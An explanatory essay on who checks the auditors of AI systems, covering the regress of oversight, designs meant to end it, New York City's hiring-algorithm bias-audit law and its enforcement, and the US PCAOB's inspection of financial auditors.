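# Who Audits the AI Auditors? The Regress of Oversight and the Designs Meant to Stop It

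## Why checking the auditors starts a regress, and the ways to stop it

An audit is a structured check of a system, company or claim against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. The company or system being examined is the auditee. Financial audits are the most familiar kind, but inspectors and consultants also audit factories, hospitals, supply chains and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give two reasons for auditing AI. Regulators cannot enforce a rule on AI systems unless someone can test whether the systems comply, and developers' claims about their products would otherwise go unverified. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year.

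Auditing assumes that a developer's own word is not enough. But an auditor's report is also someone's word, and the auditor may be careless, keen to keep a client, or working from documents the developer picked. If those are reasons to check the auditor, they also seem to be reasons to check whoever checks the auditor. This chain of checks has no obvious end, so people who design audit systems have to decide where it stops.

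### What counts as a third party

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) uses the conventional division of audits into three kinds, based on the auditor's relation to the organization being audited. In a first-party audit, an organization audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor has a stake in the organization, as a customer does in a supplier. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent body, such as a certifier or regulator. ISO also counts accreditation assessments as third-party audits. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditing or certifying body is competent and impartial, so ISO classes the people who check the certifiers as auditors too.

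Writers on AI use the same terms less consistently. Suppose an AI developer picks and pays an accounting firm to test a model. Under ISO's wording, the firm is a first-party auditor if it works on the developer's behalf and a third-party auditor if it acts as an independent certifier. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in Europe, would classify the firm as a second-party auditor because it has a contract with the developer. Cen and Alur would call it "external" and reserve "third-party" for auditors whom the auditee did not hire, such as journalists and non-profits. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) treat such inconsistencies as a reason to focus on the institutional arrangements rather than the label, which seems right. The simplest approach is to call any auditor outside the auditee a third-party auditor, and to state separately each time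 who chose the auditor and who pays.

### The argument, premise by premise

The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards whom husbands set over their wives. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture in economics, treated the line as a problem in the design of institutions. If first-level guardians need second-level guardians, the second level needs a third, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Letting each guardian watch several people at once only postpones the trouble, since the capacity for guarding runs out. Applied to audits, the argument goes like this:

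1. Nobody should rely on a claim that matters until someone other than the claimant has checked it.
2. Any checker may be incompetent, dependent on the party under examination, or deceived by it.
3. A report from such a checker is therefore one more unverified claim, and needs a check as badly as the original claim did.
4. Whoever does the new check must be a new party, since the people already in the chain are the ones in doubt.

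Checking the auditors starts a regress because the reason for checking one layer applies equally to the layer that checks it, so every checker needs another.

Premise 2 is the one that needs evidence, and Raji and colleagues offer some for each part. On competence, they point to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which regularly tested vendors' face recognition software but for years did not measure how accuracy varied between demographic groups. It therefore overlooked misidentification rates up to 100 times higher for Asian and African American people than for white men. On dependence, they cite the conflicted reporting of the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a seller of hiring software, as an example of what can happen when the audited company controls publication. On deception, when assessing AI medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration has largely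 deferred to companies' own benchmarks, based on limited retrospective data, so it can reach the wrong answer even if nobody lies.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists several ways to make auditors less dependent on the organizations they audit, including bans on selling those organizations other services, legal liability for false assurance, and having the government select the auditor. The Digital Services Act bars an auditor from serving the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. These rules make a compromised audit less likely, but each adds another checker, because someone has to enforce it.

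Drafters of AI legislation have tended to add audits without addressing who checks the auditors. In 2024 Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted at least six types of mandatory assessment in a US Senate bill, the AI Civil Rights Act, many of them third-party audits. He noted that the bill did not directly deal with auditing the auditors, and asked whether anyone should "audit the audit of the audits".

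### Six ways to stop the chain

Ending the chain requires rejecting at least one of the four premises. There are six common ways to do this, and institutions usually combine them.

The oldest way to stop the regress is to appoint a final authority whom nobody checks. This means rejecting premise 2 for one party, who is taken to be competent and honest enough. Plato took this view in the *Republic*, and Hurwicz quotes the exchange in which Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought people who could be trusted without one were rare but real, and called them intervenors. His examples included judges whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have the power to discourage it in others. But if the final authority does go wrong, nobody can correct it. In writing on AI, this authority is usually a human. Shark, in *AI auditing AI*, names the infinite regress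 as a risk of letting AI systems audit each other and concludes that human judgment must remain the final arbiter. Shark also describes humans as unable to keep up with the scale and complexity of these systems. A human final arbiter may still be the right legal arrangement, but if that description is accurate, it is hard to count on the arbiter to notice much.

External review is a check by a body that the audited chain does not appoint, pay or report to. Its defenders reject only the part of premise 2 about dependence, because an outside reviewer can still be incompetent or deceived. In the NIST case, Raji and colleagues credit an outside group, the Algorithmic Justice League, whose Gender Shades audit preceded the change in what NIST measured. Hurwicz's main example is the electorate. The officers who enforce a law and their supervisors may all be corrupt, but if the supervisors are elected,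 the voters who suffer from the corruption can vote them out.

Hurwicz also gives an example that doesn't involve an election. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs, until senior judicial officials set up a sting and prosecuted them. The arrests advanced the officials' careers. In Hurwicz's account, these outsiders were reliable because they stood to gain from finding the corruption, so he didn't need to assume they were virtuous.

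A challenge procedure lets someone with a reason to object dispute a finding and force a decision. Its designers give up premise 1 by letting people rely on an unchecked claim as long as it can still be checked. This saves a great deal of work, since an undisputed report needs no further review, and it leaves objecting to people with a motive to do it. But if the people harmed by a bad audit never hear of it, cannot read it, or cannot afford to object, the report stands and looks just like a sound one. Somebody also has to decide the disputes, so a challenge procedure usually needs another way to stop the regress at the final decision-maker.

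Bounded recursion means checking the checkers to a fixed depth, or checking a smaller sample or a narrower question at each level, so that the chain ends by design. It rejects premise 3, in particular the words "as badly". Doubt about whether an auditor did the job properly is often smaller than the original doubt about the auditee, and a smaller check may settle it. The obvious objection is that any particular stopping depth is arbitrary.

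Mutual checking in a ring drops premise 4. In Hurwicz's version, guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Hurwicz says the circle works if watching succeeds in producing truthful behavior. But three guards in this arrangement could also agree to split the treasure. Cen and Alur report that auditors customarily audit one another. Firms that take turns auditing each other have a clear motive to be lenient.

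Guimaraes and Sheedy (2017), in *Guarding the guardians*, model a political arrangement that is similar to the ring but more hopeful. In their model, rulers have nobody above them and face rebellion from inside and outside their own group. They can commit to upholding rights only by sharing power more widely than they would later like. More people then benefit from the existing order and will defend it.

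The last way to stop the regress is grounding, which ends the chain in something that people can rely on without a further checker. Hurwicz mentions parking lots with devices that slash the tires of any car leaving by an unauthorized exit, so there is no guard to bribe. The closest equivalent in computing is a mechanical proof check, in which a program confirms every step of a proof and anyone who doubts the result can run the program again. Premise 2 fails here too, since the checker has no client to please and no discretion to misuse. Grounding doesn't settle whether the right thing is being checked, because a person still has to choose where to put the device or which statement to prove.

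### The same regress in the theory of knowledge

Philosophers have worked on a closely related problem for about two thousand years. *The Regress Problem* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) introduces it with an example in which a neighbor says that a venomous snake has escaped from the zoo. The neighbor learned this from a police text message, the head of police heard it from the director of the zoo, and the director heard it from the curator of the reptile house. Each source needs another to support it. The resulting trilemma is named after the ancient skeptic Agrippa: go on giving reasons forever, stop at one, or reason in a circle.

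Each option has a modern school, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares them. Foundationalists end the regress at beliefs that are justified without support from others. Coherentists allow the circle, though most prefer to speak of a whole web of beliefs that support each other. Infinitists accept the endless chain.

An ultimate authority and a mechanical proof check are both foundations in this sense, and a ring of auditors is a crude form of coherentism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, infinitists accept that every chain of reasons anyone actually cites comes to an end. They deny only that any reason is immune to further legitimate challenge. This closely resembles a challenge procedure, where checking stops in practice but anyone with grounds can restart it.

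The usual objection to ending a regress at a foundation is that the stopping point is arbitrary. If there is a reason to stop there, that reason extends the chain, and if there is none, the choice is a whim. Institutions can handle this more easily than philosophers can, because they can stop when another layer of checking isn't worth the expense, without claiming certainty. A more important difference is that planning to check a proposition doesn't make it truer, but an auditor who expects a recheck may well do better work.

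### Two illustrations with invented numbers

For illustration (a), suppose each layer of auditors misses 20% of the faults in a system. If the misses are independent, 4% of the faults get past two layers (20% of 20%) and 0.8% get past three. Now suppose that 5% of all faults are invisible to every layer, and that each layer alone still misses 20% of all faults. The other 15 points are visible faults, so each layer misses about 15.8% of the visible ones (15/95). If those misses are independent, two layers miss the invisible 5% plus 95% × 0.158², or about 7.4% of all faults.

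| Layers | Faults missed, independent errors | Faults missed, 5% invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% |

The right-hand column can never fall below 5% because the layers have a shared blind spot, meaning that they miss some faults for the same reason. NIST's tests show how this can happen. An auditor who rechecked them against NIST's own protocol would have found them in order, because the protocol did not cover demographic groups. Shark raises the same worry about AI auditors trained on data similar to that of the systems they audit.

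The remedy is to add a different kind of layer. If the two layers that together miss 7.4% of faults are joined by a third that misses 20% of faults, whether or not the first two could detect them, the total missed falls to about 1.5%. With a third layer of the same kind as the first two, it falls only to 5.4%.

Illustration (b) concerns cost. Suppose each layer rechecks a tenth of the work of the layer below. If the first layer costs 1, the second costs 0.1, the third 0.01, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11. An infinite chain of auditors would therefore cost only about 11% more than a single layer. If the first layer does a thousand audits, the chain ends after a hundred rechecks, then ten, then one. Rechecking half the work at each layer would make the infinite chain cost twice as much as a single layer, and rechecking all of it would make the cost infinite. Fixed costs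 such as offices and directors would add to any of these figures.

So cost alone does not make this regress vicious. Philosophers call a regress vicious when it wrecks the theory or plan that generates it. In *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, Nolan (2001) argues that regresses can be vicious for several different reasons, and that in some cases the verdict depends on weighing overall drawbacks and benefits.

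The arithmetic doesn't settle where the auditors' credibility comes from in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an analogy in which Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Each person got the sugar from someone else, which leaves it unclear why there was any sugar to borrow. An endless chain of auditors raises the same puzzle if each auditor's credibility is borrowed from the next one up. One answer in the encyclopedia, from the philosopher Ricki Bliss, separates two questions. The chain explains why each member has what it has, but not why there is any of it in the chain at all. A long chain can therefore satisfy someone who wants to know whether a particular report was checked, but not someone who wants to know why to believe any of the reports.

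The effect of a bad top layer depends on how much the lower layers rely on it. Suppose that at every layer, auditors do sound work 90% of the time under a sound checker and 60% of the time under an unsound one. In a chain of four, replacing a sound top layer with an unsound one lowers the chance of sound work at the bottom by less than three percentage points (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If auditors never did sound work under an unsound checker, the same replacement would lower it by 73 points (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Stopping at a fixed depth is therefore quite defensible if auditors have some skill and conscience of their own, but it is reckless if their honesty depends entirely on who is watching.

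### What auditing the auditors buys, and what it costs

The main benefit of occasional rechecks is deterrence. Hurwicz considers rules successfully enforced when breaking them is less attractive than following them, and occasional rechecks can achieve this. For example, suppose an auditor could save $10,000 by skipping some tests. If one audit in ten is rechecked, and the recheck always finds the omission, a penalty above $100,000 makes the expected penalty larger than the saving.

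Oversight of auditors can also keep out people who cannot do the work, and it can make reports comparable. ISO's principles aim for auditors working independently to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Re-performance, in which a second auditor repeats an audit with the same access, tests whether they do. Without some such test, a buyer looking at favorable reports on two AI systems cannot tell whether the reports mean the same thing. Finance has gone furthest, with public bodies whose job is to oversee auditors.

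Checking auditors also has drawbacks. It costs money and takes time, and the time matters more when the auditee is about to release a new model. It also encourages box-ticking, because an auditor who expects an inspection has reason to do whatever the inspector can easily verify. Raji and colleagues already see this pattern in company ESG (environmental, social and governance) reports, where vague standards let certification turn into rubber-stamping.

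Auditors can also become less careful when they know someone else is checking. If this raises the miss rate of two auditors from 20% to 45% each, together they miss just over 20% of faults, so the auditee has paid for two audits that catch about as much as one careful audit would.

The last and least visible cost is that an oversight body is a new target for capture. Such a body sets rules for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. A company that wanted lenient audits across an industry might need to win over only this body, where before it would have had to win over many auditors.

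### Comfort or control

The best-known critic of adding layers of checks is Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), he described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as it spread from company accounts into medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. He argued that much of this auditing reassures people without giving them control over the work. Auditors usually examine the auditee's own systems for controlling the work rather than the work itself, and the auditee learns to keep the kind of records that auditors can examine. When a second auditor checks the first, they read the first auditor's files about the auditee's files, which adds reassurance but takes the check a step further from the work that might be faulty.

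Power observes in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that auditing requirements continue to expand despite widespread criticism from academics and practitioners. The usual explanation is that organizations adopt practices of doubtful value because doing so makes them look legitimate.

An added layer of auditing need not have the effects Power describes. Critics of his original book complained that it lacked a mechanism by which the effects of an audit society persist and change. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) concedes that his answer, a model of how audit trails shape organizations, took more than twenty years to appear. The model makes clear that the trouble comes from layers that read only paper. In a backcheck, someone else repeats part of the auditor's own measurements, at the factory or on the model, and the result can contradict the paper.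 Power's charge is therefore strong against chains in which nobody above the first layer examines the auditee directly, and much weaker against others. It can be tested by comparing audit reports with independent measurements, with and without the extra layer, to see whether the layer brings the reports closer to the truth.

Three questions get at most of what matters in any arrangement for checking auditors, whether a city, a regulator or an AI developer set it up:

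1. What ends the chain? It may be one of the six ways out or a mixture. Sometimes the chain just stops where the drafters stopped writing.
2. Who can catch the top layer if it is incompetent, dependent or deceived? A useful answer names a party with the access to notice the failure, a motive to report it and the power to force a response.
3. What does the evidence show? The best evidence compares audit conclusions with the facts they were about. Counts of audits completed or auditors accredited are much weaker, since a ritual would produce those too.

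## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: required audits with nobody checking the auditors

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that uses software to sort job applicants must have an auditor test the software. A city agency enforces this requirement, but the law puts nobody in charge of the auditors. Researchers and a state agency have since reviewed much of the auditors' published work, so there is fairly good evidence of what such a law produces.

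### What the law requires

The law covers any "automated employment decision tool", meaning software built with machine learning, statistics or similar methods that scores people, categorizes them or makes recommendations about them. Employers and employment agencies may use such a tool to screen job candidates, or employees up for promotion, only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year.

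The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which wrote the detailed rules and enforces the law, defined those words narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other factors. An employer that gives a résumé score and an interview equal weight is therefore not covered, but a competitor using the same software is covered if it gives the score slightly more weight than the interview. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition, and *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law offers no formal way to challenge their decision.

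DCWP defines an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". The auditor must not have helped use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, they must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material financial interest in either. These are third-party auditors in the broad sense, but the auditee still chooses and pays them. An employer can hire an auditor or ask the tool's vendor for an audit, and several employers can rely on the same audit.

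The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The figures below are for four of the seven racial and ethnic groups in a worked example from DCWP's rule.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
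| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

For Black applicants, the selection rate is 170 out of 390, or 43.6%, which divided by 51.7% gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The auditor does the same for men and women, and then for each combination of sex and race. The combinations can show a larger gap. In DCWP's example, Black men have an impact ratio of 0.81. If a tool scores people without selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. That share is a poor guide for an employer that interviews only the top tenth.

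US federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In another of DCWP's examples, a "culture fit" score gives white applicants an impact ratio of 0.58. Under Local Law 144, an employer could publish that result and keep using the tool, though federal discrimination law would still apply.

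Before using a tool, employers must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of their website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and impact ratios for each group, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. They don't have to send the audit to the city, and the city keeps no public collection of audits.

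### Where the chain stops

Neither the law nor DCWP's rule requires auditors to hold a license, follow a professional standard or open their files to an inspector. The duties and fines fall on employers and employment agencies. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An auditor who does an audit badly faces no penalty under the law, although the client might. DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains how to report employers and employment agencies.

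DCWP's definition of an independent auditor deals mainly with the auditor's dependence on the auditee. The word "capable" could also mean that auditors must be competent, but nobody checks whether they are. The rule also leaves a good deal to the auditor's discretion, including, according to Cen and Alur, how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Auditors were unsure what the job involved. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Interviewees disagreed widely about what makes an auditor legitimate, and the researchers counted four different roles that auditors played. Interviewees also described great difficulty in getting data from employers and vendors. Most employers lease their tools, so typically neither the employer nor the auditor it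 hires can examine the underlying model or its training data. Such an auditor has to work with whatever the client or vendor sends, and is therefore easy to mislead.

Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Their interview sample was small, some auditors with published audits declined to take part, and some of the researchers belonged to organizations that had commented on the draft rules. The interviews also took place in the law's first six months. Still, the complaint about access is credible because it came from people selling these audits, who had little to gain from saying they couldn't see what they were auditing.

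### What researchers found in the published audits

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit report.

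The study can't show whether the 95% without a report were breaking the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have an audit it hasn't published. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify any that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also leaned toward professional jobs, since the researchers built it mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates.

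The published reports looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors in the companion interview study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. A published ratio of 0.7 would be useful evidence in a discrimination case, which can cost an employer far more than the $547,500 that Wright and colleagues give as the maximum fine for a year of daily violations.

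Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later examined the quality of the audits in *Auditing the Audits*. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier figure of nine in 386, because one report can contain dozens of ratios and a few low ones can be spread across many reports.

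Some of the audits were very poor. The rule lets an auditor use "test data" when an employer doesn't have enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results couldn't show how the tool treats anyone. In 54% of all audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under DCWP's definition because the most-selected group is supposed to be the denominator. Auditors had chosen the comparison group in different ways. One auditor gave "passed" verdicts even when the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no failing verdict in any of its audits.

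Missing information about applicants was a wider problem, affecting 83% of the audits. In DCWP's own example, the calculation leaves out 250 people the tool assessed whose race or sex was unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to just under 0.80. If all 250 were, it would fall to 0.51. Gerchick and colleagues did similar calculations for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they consider unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure would be 28%.

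Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of these problems to breaches of the rules. An auditor can leave out applicants of unknown race, pool data from several employers and measure everything at the median, and still comply. An inspector who checked the audits against DCWP's rule would therefore miss the same problems as the auditors.

These researchers had no official role and could see only what employers had posted. They spent hundreds of hours finding and organizing the audits, partly because employers and auditors sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They could identify tables that contradicted themselves, but to check whether the numbers in a consistent table were true, they would have needed to redo the calculations from the original applicant records.

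### The State Comptroller's audit

The first official check came from the New York State Comptroller, an elected official whose office audits state and local agencies. In December 2025 the office published an audit of how DCWP enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe the audit's methods and recommendations. They wrote for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, so they had a commercial interest. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, reports the same main numbers.

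DCWP had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Some concerned the posting of results. Others concerned matters that nobody was responsible for checking: the quality of the bias audits, their data and methods, and the independence of the auditors who conducted them.

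The 17 are potential violations that no tribunal has ruled on, and one company may account for several. But the gap is too wide to be explained by differences of judgment. If half of the 17 turned out not to be violations, DCWP would still have caught only about one in eight of the rest. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller attributed the gap to DCWP's staff not using the agency's own "Enforcement Workbook" or seeking technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

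The choice of companies probably made the law look better than it was. DCWP had taken the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, the institutions behind the two studies of published audits, so every company on the list had posted an audit that outsiders could find. The comparison left out employers that had posted no audit, the great majority of Wright and colleagues' sample.

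The Comptroller's auditors also tested the complaints system by posing as members of the public and calling 311, the city's line for inquiries and complaints. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report that a city operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about, and that staff did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools. DCWP had not examined why it received so few complaints.

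This matters because DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In testimony on a city bill, DCWP said it had not received a significant number of complaints about the law and would continue with an "education-first approach". Low numbers are weak evidence of compliance when most callers can't get through. Even a perfect telephone line would have had a limited effect, since rejected applicants have a motive to object but usually can't know that a tool was involved. The trained students looked through 17 to 19 pages of an employer's website on average, and often still found neither a notice nor an audit.

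Observers disagree about whether DCWP could have done more. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's auditors say that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. The law's text partly supports both views. It lets the city's lawyers bring any action "appropriate or necessary" to correct a violation without waiting for a complaint, but it doesn't give DCWP any special power to demand an employer's records. DCWP doesn't need that power to read audits already posted online.

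### A reviewer that could only recommend

The Comptroller's audit is a good example of external review. DCWP neither appoints nor pays the Comptroller, whose office chose its own methods and gathered its own evidence. The auditors made phone calls without DCWP's knowledge, repeated the agency's reviews, and searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for employers and vendors the agency might have missed. If they had only interviewed officials and read the agency's procedures, they would have found an enforcement workbook and might have given the agency credit for having one.

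The office could not compel DCWP to act. It made 13 recommendations, and DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. The agency promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, closer review of bias audits, monitoring of whether employers renew them each year, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It also said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited.

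DCWP resisted the recommendations that would have tested that belief. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also did not commit to investigating all 17 potential violations that the Comptroller's auditors had identified, though it said it might look at some. The auditors had an independent mandate and good evidence, but only DCWP could act on their findings, and it was free to leave most of them alone. The Comptroller answers to voters, like the elected supervisors in Hurwicz's example, but probably few people would base their vote on the enforcement of a hiring-software law.

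The same office later reviewed how New York City's own agencies use AI. City & State (2026) reported that one of the office's concerns was that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesman replied that officials were reviewing the report and its recommendations.

### What changed in 2026

The biggest change at DCWP in 2026 was a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes more funding, more staff and a more aggressive approach across DCWP's work. This addresses part of DCWP's complaint about resources, but does not by itself show that anyone is reading bias audits more carefully. Repeating the Comptroller's comparison on a new set of companies would test that.

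New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including those for hiring, affect employees. In May, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP. According to Hoodline (2026), the office would run an online complaint portal, advise the public and recommend enforcement, and supporters present it as a remedy for gaps in enforcing Local Law 144.

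A working portal would fix the misrouted calls, but it would still depend on job seekers to notice that something was wrong. An applicant who reads a bias audit cannot tell whether the auditor used data from real applicants or random numbers unless the auditor discloses it. Checking this requires a body that can ask for the data. The proposals to accredit AI auditors would create one, but New York's employers, vendors and auditors still work without it.

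## The US overseer of financial auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, mainly to check the auditors of public companies. People who want an oversight body for AI auditors often take it as their model. The PCAOB's inspectors have reopened thousands of audits. Researchers have studied the results, one large firm has cheated on the inspections, and Congress has come close to abolishing the board.

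### Peer review and Enron

Before 2002, American accounting firms checked one another. In 1977, while Congress was considering whether to regulate auditors, the profession's association set up a scheme in which firms that audited public companies had another firm review their work every three years. The firm under review chose and paid the reviewer. A Public Oversight Board supervised the scheme, but the board was funded by the profession and could not punish anyone. In 2000, the board wanted to examine whether firms were obeying the rules on independence from clients, but the profession refused to pay for it.

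Enron used partnerships to keep debts off its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved those accounts year after year, and in 2000 earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated several years of profits, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. At about the same time, Deloitte & Touche completed a peer review of Andersen and gave it a clean report.

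A reviewer who samples a firm's audits every three years can easily miss a bad one, even a very large one. It is more damning that no peer reviewer had failed any of the largest firms in a quarter of a century. In this scheme, which was close to Hurwicz's ring of guards, each firm knew that one of its few big competitors would soon review it, and all of them wanted investors to think well of big accounting firms.

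In June 2002 WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed a fraud of several billion dollars. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month with almost no votes against it.

### From a company's accounts to Congress

The Act created several layers of oversight. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside firm audits them. The company pays for the audit, but its managers no longer choose the auditor. The audit committee, a group of directors independent of management, chooses the firm.

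| Who is under examination | Who does the checking | Who chooses the checker | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's managers | Audit firm | The company's audit committee | The company |
| Audit firm | PCAOB | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Public companies and broker-dealers, through a fee |
| PCAOB | SEC | The President, with the Senate's consent | Congress, through the federal budget |
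| SEC | Congress and the courts | Voters choose Congress; the President nominates judges | Taxpayers |

The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation. Only two of its five members may be current or former certified public accountants, a limit meant to stop the profession from running it. The board registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms, and writes auditing standards. A firm that loses its registration can no longer audit US public companies.

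Audit firms do not choose their inspectors or negotiate the price of an inspection, which removes the most obvious fault of peer review. According to the SEC (2026), the fee that provides most of the board's money will raise $280.3 million from public companies and $25.7 million from broker-dealers in 2026.

The SEC, which regulates the US securities markets, appoints the board's members, approves its budget and rules, and can overturn its sanctions. A firm that loses before the SEC can appeal to a federal court. Congress can hold hearings, change the law or abolish the board. Because voters elect Congress, the chain of oversight ends with people far removed from the audits themselves.

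### How an inspection works

Every year, the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies. It inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Six firms are large enough for annual inspections. The largest are the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), whose clients account for about 80% of the market value of US public companies.

PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes the steps of an inspection. Inspectors first select completed audits, and the firm has no say in which. PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* explains that they choose most audits because the accounts seem especially likely to contain a serious error, and the rest at random so that firms can't predict the selection. Within each audit, they examine only certain areas, such as revenue or loan losses. They read the working papers (the auditor's record of what it tested and found) and interview the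 people who did the work.

If something seems to be missing, the inspectors discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents. If they are still not satisfied, they send the firm a written comment form, and it can reply. The firm then gets a draft of the full report. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, describes the later stages in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The firm has 30 days to contest the draft with the board, which can change any finding. After the board approves the report, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review findings before they become public.

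Part I of the report is public. Its first section, Part I.A, covers the most serious deficiencies, in which the firm signed an audit opinion without enough evidence to support it. Other sections cover lesser breaches of the standards and apparent breaches of the independence rules. The report lists the companies as "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on, so shareholders usually can't tell whether their company had a deficient audit.

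Part II criticizes the firm's overall system for controlling the quality of its work. The law keeps these criticisms private for 12 months, and if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction in that time, they stay private for good. This gives firms a strong incentive to fix the problems, but a company choosing an auditor that year may not know about them. Firms can tell their clients' audit committees about the criticisms, but the committees may have to ask even for the public part of the report. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem* quotes an adviser who has to request inspection reports and thinks firms should have to supply them every year.

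A deficiency finding carries no penalty. Inspectors can refer a case to the SEC, other authorities, or the board's enforcement division, which can bring disciplinary proceedings. The board can fine firms and individuals, bar people from audit work, and revoke a firm's registration.

The inspectors normally see only what the auditor kept and what the company has published. They have no direct access to the company's managers or books, so they can often establish that an auditor had too little evidence but not whether the accounts were wrong. Power's complaint about auditors who read files about files applies to these inspectors too. Their inspections are not backchecks, although the interviews and the freedom to choose any audit make them harder to stage-manage than a review of procedures.

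### Whether inspections improve audits

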